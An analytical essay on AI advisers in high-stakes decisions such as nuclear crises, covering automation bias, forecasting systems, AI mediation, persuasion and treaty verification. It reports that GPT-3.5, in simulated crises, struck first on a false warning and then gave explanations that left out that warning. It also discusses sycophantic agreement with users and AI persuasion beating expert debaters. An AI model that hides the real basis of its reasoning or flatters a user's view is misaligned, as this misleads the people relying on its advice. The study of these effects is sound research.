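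The meta-analysis supports a modest version of the fourth premise, that AI advice helps people decide. It gives less support to the claim that keeping a person in charge combines human and machine strengths. For decisions such as granting bail, it could even support leaving the decision to an algorithm that outperforms people, but nobody knows whether a leader or a machine would do better alone in a nuclear crisis.

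### Knowing when to overrule

Suppose a leader repeatedly has to choose between two options. Alone, she is right 70 per cent of the time. Her AI adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 decisions, both will be right 630 times and both will be wrong 30 times. They will disagree 340 times, and the adviser will be right in 270 of those cases and the leader in 70.

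| What the leader does when they disagree | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always overrules the adviser | 700 |
| Overrules it half the time, at random | 800 |
| Overrules it in 50 of the 70 cases where she is right, but also in 100 of the 270 where she is wrong | 850 |
| Always follows the adviser | 900 |
| Overrules it in 50 of the 70 cases where she is right, and in only 20 of the 270 where she is wrong | 930 |
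| Overrules it only when she is right | 970 |

The leader improves on her adviser only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it, because each mistaken overruling cancels out a justified one. She is right in only about a fifth of their disagreements, so disagreeing with the adviser is not a good enough reason to overrule it. She needs a further sign that it is wrong, such as a fact it didn't have.

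More generally, if the adviser is right with probability *a*, the leader improves on its advice only by being more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to overrule bad advice as good advice. This threshold rises with the adviser's accuracy, from nine times when the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time to 99 times when it is right 99 per cent of the time.

By the same calculation, a participant who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment would have scored about 88 per cent on the hotel reviews and 95 per cent on the birds in the table. This assumes that people's mistakes and the AI's were independent. The participants who judged birds came close, with 90 per cent. Those who judged reviews scored 69 per cent and would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

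This example treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in a nuclear crisis some are far worse than others. Suppose that launching at a false alarm is 100 times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack. The leader should then launch only if the chance that the attack is real is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Advice from an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time isn't enough by itself to justify a launch. Because real attacks are so rare, the adviser's warnings might also be right much less often than its other advice, as with the Soviet satellites in 1983. The leader should therefore reject any launch recommendation that lacks independent confirmation, even though rejecting her adviser's other recommendations would usually be a mistake.

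### Too much trust and too little

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can erode a person's meaningful control over an AI system. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). People make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

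Armed forces have both relied too much on automated systems and wrongly rejected their information. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews usually relied on automatic settings, and failures in the batteries' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to a 2026 study by Kahn and others, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress.

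How much overconfidence matters depends on the task. Horowitz (2026) contrasts a calculator that splits a restaurant bill with an algorithm that looks for missile launches but was trained on too little data and is vulnerable to hacking. People who expect either to be infallible will stop looking for errors, but only a missed error in the missile algorithm could start a war. He also describes "trust gaps", periods when a technology has improved but people have not yet regained their confidence in it.

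*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to AI advice on a simple military task. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

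People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in response to the algorithm about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people who knew a little more, then fell to 16 per cent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners learn enough to become confident but not enough to see their mistakes. People who got every practice round right later changed their answers less often (18 per cent of the time) than those who got every round wrong (more than 25 per cent).

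But changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of bias, because the new answer might be right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from a system that might be more accurate. When people who had done badly in practice changed their answers, they were right about half the time if they knew little about AI, but nearly 70 per cent of the time if they knew a lot. Knowing about AI seems to have helped them judge which advice to take.

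### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, but many of those trials involved good advice. Looking only at trials with bad advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

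The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians. It mattered little to the cadets whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain these results but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent, so many cadets had better reasons to keep their original answers. A statistical adjustment may not fully correct for such a large gap. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Once the researchers allowed for other differences, people's knowledge of AI did not predict whether they would follow bad advice, so lessons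 about AI may not have protected the cadets.

Both groups appeared to reject good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The study classed 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians' as rejections of correct advice. These figures probably exaggerate their distrust. The algorithm was right in only about half the trials, so the cadets' figure would mean they rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Many had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change their answer. The researchers concede that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

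Real officers may get less time to check such advice as armed forces use AI to speed up their decisions. During the war against Iran in 2026, American commanders reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines and analyses battlefield data, to get targeting information within minutes instead of hours or days. The cadets' good results came from rounds in which they could still check the advice against a picture, but an officer approving targets from a mass of combined data may have nothing similar to check it against.

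### A false warning with the evidence in view

A smaller experiment put people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao summarises an undergraduate thesis in which 113 people each faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, participants saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean attack and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked.

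One group had no AI. The other two received risk assessments that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, although Tao had written them in advance. One of these groups saw reliable assessments in all four early crises. The other saw one serious error, a very high estimate in a crisis with little sign of danger. In the fifth crisis, the indicators again looked fairly safe, but the model put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

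| Experience before the fifth crisis | Share who struck first |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| An AI that had failed once | 9.1% |
| An AI that had always been reliable | 31.4% |

The groups were small. The percentages and the total number of participants fit 3 strikes among 34 people, 4 among 44 and 11 among 35. With 35 people, the true strike rate for the reliable AI could be from about 19 to 48 per cent, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant.

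The model's estimate was based only on the 25 indicators that participants could also see, so it gave them no new facts. The model might still have interpreted the indicators better than participants did, but four successes are weak evidence of that. A system that is right four times in a row could have an error rate as high as 53 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. People tended to strike once they believed the chance of an attack was above about 61 per cent, so anyone who accepted the model's estimate of 67 per cent was above that threshold.

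It is hard to say whether a real leader would resist better. Most participants said they had no relevant expertise, and they knew nobody would die. Tao notes that real officials might take more care, but they would also be under much greater stress and might have seen the system work for years. The experiment also had no group that received the same warning from a human analyst. People might have trusted a respected colleague just as readily, in which case the problem would be deference to advice in general.

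The political scientist Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals for his article *Bolts from the blue*, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School. Some participants had no AI, some had AI as a decision aid, and some faced a crisis in which AI had authority to make decisions. Participants with a decision aid behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis. When AI was in charge of several areas, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence.

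Hesitation could prevent a war if the alarm is false or lead to deaths if it is real, so this result doesn't show that people decided better or worse. But it is evidence against the fear that any use of AI makes leaders reckless. *Devil on the Shoulder*, a paper presented at a conference in June 2026, argues that AI advice could push nuclear decisions towards aggression by speeding them up and making an uncertain situation look certain. Tao's results fit that argument better than Whyte's. Whyte's participants may have been cautious partly because an AI with so much authority was unfamiliar to them. In another of his experiments, security professionals also became more hesitant and more doubtful of their abilities when AI alone carried out an attack than when human hackers did.

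If the caution comes only from unfamiliarity, it will fade as AI becomes routine. Whyte thinks experience alone will not remove it, because people are also unsure who is in command and who is morally responsible. Even so, a government can't count on its officials staying wary of a system they use every day and that is nearly always right.

### Advisers that agree too easily

AI advice can also reinforce a leader's mistakes. Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can encourage it, since the people who score a model's answers may prefer the ones that support their own opinions.

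Suppose the leader with the 90 per cent adviser tells it her opinion before asking for a recommendation, and it adopts her answer in half of the 340 cases where it would have disagreed. It then replaces 135 right answers with wrong ones and 35 wrong answers with right ones, so its advice is right 800 times out of 1,000 instead of 900. The leader is unlikely to notice, because the adviser now agrees with her in 830 cases instead of 660. When they agree, they are right only about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent when the adviser did not defer to her.

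Such an adviser would reinforce the hawkish biases that Kahneman and Renshon describe in a leader who was already suspicious. If she said that a rival's troop movements looked like preparations for war, the adviser would help her find reasons to think so. Human advisers do this too, and Cerf's proposed digital twin could have a similar fault.

Tao's thesis also tested how easily models accept a conclusion they are given. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the human role in the same crises, ten times in each condition. Without an AI assessment, neither ever struck first in the fifth crisis. After a series of reliable assessments, GPT-3.5 followed the false warning in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. The models deferred to another system's advice, not a user's opinion, so this was not a direct test of sycophancy, but they too accepted a stated conclusion despite contrary evidence beside it.

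The models' explanations made the problem harder to detect. In five of its nine strikes, GPT-3.5 gave explanations that omitted the AI warning and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the result is still a reason not to treat agreement between models as independent confirmation. If a government uses several systems to assess a threat, Tao recommends training them differently and withholding each system's conclusions from the others.

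### What helps people use advice well

Seeing the AI fail had the largest effect in Tao's experiment. A single bad mistake during the early crises reduced first strikes from 31.4 to 9.1 per cent, and armed forces could easily stage such failures in training. But the people who had seen the AI fail did about as well as those who had no AI, which suggests that they stopped following its advice. The experiment had no final crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading. Such training may protect people from bad advice by making them ignore good advice too, in which case the AI would add little.

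Reliable systems also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. When a system is right 99 per cent of the time, people find it harder to do better by overruling it and get less practice in noticing its mistakes. Regular exercises with deliberate errors could help keep them alert, as long as the exercises also included correct warnings that people were tempted to dismiss.

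More general education about AI may help, but the multi-country survey suggests that a little could be worse than none. People with some knowledge changed their answers more readily than people with almost none, and only those with the most knowledge changed theirs less readily. The survey compared people who already had different levels of knowledge, so it doesn't show what a course would do. Education would also do little good if procedures required officers to trust the system too much. Kahn and colleagues warn that such procedures could cause serious errors even if the officers had no automation bias.

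In the meta-analysis, neither showing people how confident the AI was nor explaining its reasoning made a significant difference on average, though either might be expected to help people decide when to overrule it. A confidence figure can help only if it is accurate and people know how to use it. If a model is right only 70 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence, showing that figure will make people trust it too much. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can also increase misplaced trust, and designs that make people check the answer for themselves work best.

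A leader could also be required to record her own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, so the results can't show whether it reduced automation bias. It would at least reveal when she and the AI disagree, and she may look harder at the evidence before changing an answer she has committed to. But she might also defend that answer out of pride. She should keep her answer from the AI until it has made its recommendation, because a sycophantic model might repeat her opinion.

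People and AI could also divide the work. In most of the pooled experiments on decisions, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person chose between them. Vaccaro and colleagues think the AI should do only the parts it is clearly better at. They found three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance. The average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.22, but with so few results, that gain could easily be due to chance. In a nuclear crisis, the AI might track objects and compare their paths with known satellite launches, while people judged whether an attack made political sense. Neither would redo the other's work, but a tracking error could still mislead the people.

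Staff could record a leader's decisions in exercises to find out whether she overrules her AI adviser wisely. They would need to count both how often she rejected good advice and how often she caught bad advice. If the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, 100 exercises would include only about ten bad recommendations, so a reliable answer would require several hundred exercises. Few presidents would have time for that, though the officers who interpret warnings for them might.

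## AI tools for forecasting, deliberation and agreement

Most studies of AI advice examine one person making one decision, often within minutes or seconds. Other proposals would use AI much earlier, to help governments and the public see a danger coming, agree on a response and check that everyone keeps the agreement. If these tools worked, fewer leaders would have to make a critical decision in ten minutes.

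Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the programme in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They consider rapid AI progress the greatest source of existential risk, but think some uses of AI would reduce the danger. Forecasting and fact-checking systems could help people understand what is true or likely. Other tools could help rivals negotiate, or verify that they are keeping a treaty. A third group would tackle particular threats, for instance by stopping anyone from making a virus that could start a pandemic. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika had already included better forecasting and decision-making in a broad research agenda for AI safety, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022).

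Qureshi (2025), writing for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, made a more cautious case in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. Qureshi argues that most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand the situation, fail to foresee the consequences or can't find a solution that suits everyone. Unlike Persson and Savulescu, who wanted to change people's motives, Qureshi would only correct these mistakes.

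### Building the safeguard first

The programme depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a new weapon will become easy to build in 24 months, and an AI system that could verify compliance with a ban on it will be ready in 27. If each month without a ban carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the three-month gap adds a risk of about 6 per cent. Finishing the verification system four months sooner would close the gap. If the system was already due in 12 months, the same effort would not reduce the risk from this weapon.

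Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to speed up the development and adoption of a useful tool. Developers could collect the data it needs, such as records of past mistakes or researchers' working notes. They could write tests that show whether the tool is improving, and build software that helps an existing model do the job. AI companies could reserve computing power for it. Better privacy protection or a simpler interface might persuade institutions to adopt it sooner. Qureshi points out that scientists had proved the technology behind the mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the Covid-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020.

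Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that perhaps 30 per cent of people in the existential risk field should make this work a focus now, and that more than half might eventually do so. They argue that the work is neglected, that many people can do it in parallel and that, unlike slowing down dangerous AI, it needs no political consensus. These are reasons for more people to do this work, but they don't show why the share should be 30 per cent. Qureshi asks for only a few hundred people because this work is immature and some projects could do harm.

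One possible harm is faster AI progress overall. If work on the verification system also brought the weapon forward by four months, the gap would still be three months and everyone would have less time to prepare. Qureshi replies that a small project adds very little to the billions already going into AI, and that developers can choose safer tools. A fact-checker seems less dangerous than a forecasting system, which might also make AI better at planning. This is a good defence of a few hundred people choosing carefully, but a weaker one of a programme that absorbs half the field and attracts investment.

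### Can AI predict better than the best people?

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. They count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the difference between that number and the forecast probability. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the true chance is 80 per cent, her expected score is

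0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

Saying 50 per cent would give her 0.25, and saying 95 per cent would give her about 0.18 on average. She therefore does best by reporting what she believes.

Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, set the hardest human standard for AI to match. A 2015 study found that they could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. ForecastBench is the institute's continuing test. It generates some questions from databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics, and takes the rest from prediction platforms, where people forecast or bet on events.

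The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. On the questions from prediction platforms, which tend to need more judgement about unusual events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The overall comparison had a *p*-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. This result is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. The institute also warned that it had to extrapolate because its superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024.

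Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better than individuals. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, also had access to the prediction market's prices, and its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. A system that mostly copies a market will score well where a good market exists, but it will be of little use to a government with a question nobody is betting on. Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the leading systems also mostly copy the market.

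Its example of superior human judgement is less convincing. In September 2025, superforecasters were 100 per cent sure that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, while the market's estimate was in the low nineties and an AI system's was below 90 for a time. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecast of 90 per cent would have scored 0.01 and a forecast of 100 per cent 0, so one such success is very weak evidence of who judges better.

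Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses fresh human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. A negative number in the table means that the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
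| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027, and these results make that plausible.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months. Telling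 the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the startups, calls recent tournament successes more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head contests.

AI forecasters are already faster and cheaper than human teams. A superforecasting team can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one startup's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A ministry could therefore ask for hundreds of forecasts and rerun them every morning, which would be worth doing even if the AI were only as accurate as the human team.

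But the speed of this progress also supports the objection that companies will build these tools without help from people worried about existential risk. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy forecasting tools, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, though the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government too. Qureshi had predicted that finance would pay for forecasting tools and recommended working on what the market neglects, including ethical reasoning tools and forecasts that nobody can trade on.

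### Rare disasters give little feedback

Forecasts of global catastrophes are among the most neglected and the hardest to grade. Suppose the true chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, and one forecaster says 1 per cent while another says 0.1 per cent. In a year without a war, the first scores 0.0001 and the second 0.000001. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster who underestimates the danger by a factor of ten looks slightly better. The accurate forecaster would have the better overall score after a war, but there is about a 61 per cent chance of no war in 50 years.

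An AI that matches superforecasters on interest rates and elections might therefore be badly wrong about nuclear war without anyone finding out. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* discusses a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave much lower estimates of existential risk than experts did. The superforecasters' records on short-term questions are a reason to take them seriously, but don't settle who is right about events that have never happened.

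Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by predicting the steps that might lead to a disaster. Border clashes and weapons tests happen often enough to show whether a forecaster estimates their chances accurately. But the errors can multiply. If a war requires three steps and a forecaster overestimates the chance of each by a fifth, her estimate for the war will be about 73 per cent too high.

Long-term forecasts have a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test in which one startup's AI estimated the chance that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. After five minutes it gave 7 per cent, citing the great variety of cold viruses and the likelihood that people would not bother with preventive treatment. The reasons are sensible, but no one can score the forecast until 2040, and a single outcome could not show whether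 7 per cent was a better estimate than 3 or 15.

Progress in AI has also been unusually hard to predict. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. One explanation is that forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past, which works badly when a field is speeding up. This is a problem for Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, who most want AI to foresee new technologies and their strategic effects.

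### What would happen if we did something else?

A government often needs to know how its choice would change the danger. A conditional forecast estimates the chance of one event if another happens. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the blog expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind superforecasters.

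Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose one year in five is tense, and a country moves missiles to its border in 80 per cent of tense years but only 10 per cent of calm ones. The chance of war is 5 per cent in a tense year and 0.1 per cent in a calm one, whether or not the country moves the missiles. War would follow in about 3.4 per cent of the years in which it moved them and 0.4 per cent of the others. A leader might conclude that moving the missiles makes war nine times as likely, although in this example it has no effect.

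An AI could try to correct for this by comparing years that were equally tense. It could also consider far more combinations of circumstances than a human team, but it would have to know which ones mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one choice and see what follows. Researchers can't replay real history this way, so the game lets them check whether an AI mistakes something that predicts an outcome for something that causes it. An AI that passes might still misunderstand a real government.

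### Forecasters who use AI

Several trials have tested whether people forecast better with an AI assistant. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people access to assistants built on GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old. They designed one assistant to give good forecasting advice and another to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. According to a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), AI assistance can improve people's accuracy even when the assistant is overconfident, but the trial did not establish why. Participants may have benefited just from having to discuss their reasoning, in which case even a simple questionnaire might help.

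Ming's (2026) pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, suggests that how people use AI matters a great deal. Ming asked teams in Berkeley, California, to forecast real events that people were betting on, with each person entering a separate forecast. Only some teams had a language model. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so someone who always said 50 per cent would score 25.

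| Forecaster | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone | 4 models | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check their own first guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Prediction market | – | 3.5 |

The people who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had said 50 per cent every time. Ming thinks they treated the AI as confirmation and became more sure of their opinions. People in the most successful group looked for events that might upset the forecast and left the AI to handle the data. They also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's points of view.

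Ming sorted people into these groups after watching how they worked, so the study can't show that anyone would improve by copying the successful nine. The claim that these nine matched or exceeded the market is also hard to reconcile with their average, which was slightly worse than the market's. Together, the 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, only a little better than people without AI and much worse than AI alone, as one would expect from the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

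A leader who wants the most accurate short-term forecast may therefore do better to use the AI's answer as it is than to have her staff revise it. Good human forecasters can still help when they know something the AI doesn't. Consulting more AI systems does not always improve accuracy. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. The 2026 survey reports that discussion between models improves accuracy when the models are different, but not when they are copies of one model.

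### When leaders ignore a good forecast

Better forecasts prevent disasters only if somebody acts on them. Qureshi mentions governments that ignored climate scientists for decades and responded badly to early warnings about Covid-19. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concedes that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than producing them.

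Accurate forecasts may not be enough to improve decisions if leaders have bad incentives. Suppose that spending $1 billion on vaccines would prevent an epidemic that would cost $50 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of the epidemic is above 2 per cent. A forecast that raises the estimate from 1 to 3 per cent should therefore change the decision, but one that raises it from 5 to 8 per cent should not. Now suppose the leader expects voters to blame her for the whole cost of the vaccines but only a tenth of the cost of an epidemic, because it would probably happen after she left office. She will wait until the chance is above 20 per cent, even though she understands the forecast perfectly well.

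Successful warnings can also look like mistakes. If an AI gives a 60 per cent chance of a famine and a government prevents it by sending food, the AI gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would have got for saying 50 per cent. Officials who remember only that the famine never came may trust the next warning less. The AI should give two forecasts, one for what will happen if the government acts and one for what will happen if it doesn't. If the government acts, researchers can score only the first.

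AI could still help by explaining its reasons, updating a forecast daily and letting a sceptical minister change an assumption to see whether the answer changes. A government could also decide in advance to release emergency money if a forecast rises above a certain level. That would give the leader less chance to delay, but she would have to agree to the rule first.

### The Habermas Machine

Disagreement can prevent action even when everyone accepts the forecast. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator to look for common ground and described it in *Science* in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people should settle public questions through fair and reasoned discussion.

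In this system, each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question about public policy. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winning statement. The members then write criticisms, which the system uses to revise the statement.

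The criticisms matter because a statement can win a vote even if a minority strongly dislikes it. Suppose five people rate two statements out of ten. Three give the first statement 7 and the second 6, while the other two give the first 1 and the second 6. The first statement wins the vote by three to two, although everybody finds the second acceptable. A round of criticism lets the two dissenters try to change the winning statement. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements took account of dissenting views while keeping to the majority's general position.

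More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators in the main comparison were ordinary participants. But unlike a human, the AI can mediate for thousands of groups at once, so even an AI slightly worse than human mediators might let far more people take part in decisions.

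The experiment is weaker evidence about preventing a catastrophe. Its participants were members of the public, who had no military power and lost nothing if they changed their minds. Governments may disagree because their interests conflict, and a well-worded statement won't remove that conflict. The Habermas Machine also does not check facts, so people using it can agree on something false. In 1962, a mediator might have found wording about Cuba that Washington and Moscow both liked, but it would have been of little use if neither side could check whether the missiles had gone.

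### An adviser that is too persuasive

Any AI that helps people deliberate could also push them towards a particular conclusion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how strong that push could be in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Christopher Summerfield, one of the researchers, had also worked on the Habermas Machine.

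In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

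| Human persuader | Change in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching in the last row was part of a second experiment, in which debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then used more factual claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. In a later experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

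Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more. Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The results cover text conversations, and the opinion figures come from ratings people gave right after the conversations. A speech or a twenty-year friendship might influence a president differently. But the same AI could argue for whichever policy its instructions named, so its success in persuading people doesn't show that its conclusion is right. A leader who finds an AI's case for a treaty or a war overwhelmingly convincing should consider that it might have argued the opposite equally well.

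Limiting a mediator's replies to 50 words might remove much of its advantage and would be easy to check, but it would also remove useful information. Another remedy is to give each side its own AI, but then the better-funded side might win. For deliberation, the safer design is a system that drafts statements from what people have already written and has no target of its own, though someone would still have to check that nobody had given it one.

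### Agreements between rivals

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think AI could also help rivals find agreements they would otherwise miss. Suppose country A would scrap 100 missiles if B scrapped at least 70, and B would scrap up to 90 in return. Neither wants to reveal its limit, because the other would then insist on that limit. Both could tell their limits to a confidential AI mediator, which might propose that A scrap 100 and B scrap 80. Qureshi imagines such systems simulating thousands of hours of negotiation before suggesting a deal.

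A confidential mediator can't prevent governments from lying to it. If A claims to need 85 and B claims to offer only 75, both hoping for better terms, the mediator will report that no agreement is possible. AI would do the most good where talks fail because there are too many issues and too little time, and less where each side is holding out for a better deal.

The next difficulty is trusting a rival to keep an agreement. In the earlier arms race, each country gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both arm, and 4 if it arms while its rival holds back. Suppose they sign a treaty to hold back, and a country that discovers cheating will arm in response, which leaves both with 2. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, cheating yields an average of 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*. This is less than the 3 from complying only if *d* is above one half. With good enough verification, the treaty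 can therefore hold between selfish governments, even though a bare promise would fail.

AI could raise the chance of detection by making inspections cheaper. Suppose a country has 1,000 military sites and breaks the treaty at ten of them. Inspectors who check 50 sites at random have about a 40 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten, so cheating is worth the risk. If AI could search enough camera footage, satellite images and factory records to check 300 sites equally well, the chance would be about 97 per cent, and cheating would no longer be worth the risk. But if the system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites, those 300 checks would produce about three false accusations. Human inspectors would have to investigate the flagged sites before anyone armed in response.

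### Inspecting without learning secrets

Governments often refuse intrusive inspections because an inspector who can find a banned weapon can also learn about legal ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest an AI inspector that both sides could trust not to leak what it sees.

1. The two governments agree on exactly what the treaty forbids and on the few answers that the system may give, such as "compliant" or "needs investigation".
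2. Experts from both sides examine the software and test it on sites where they have deliberately hidden violations.
3. They install it on a computer that both sides have inspected and that has no connection to an outside network.
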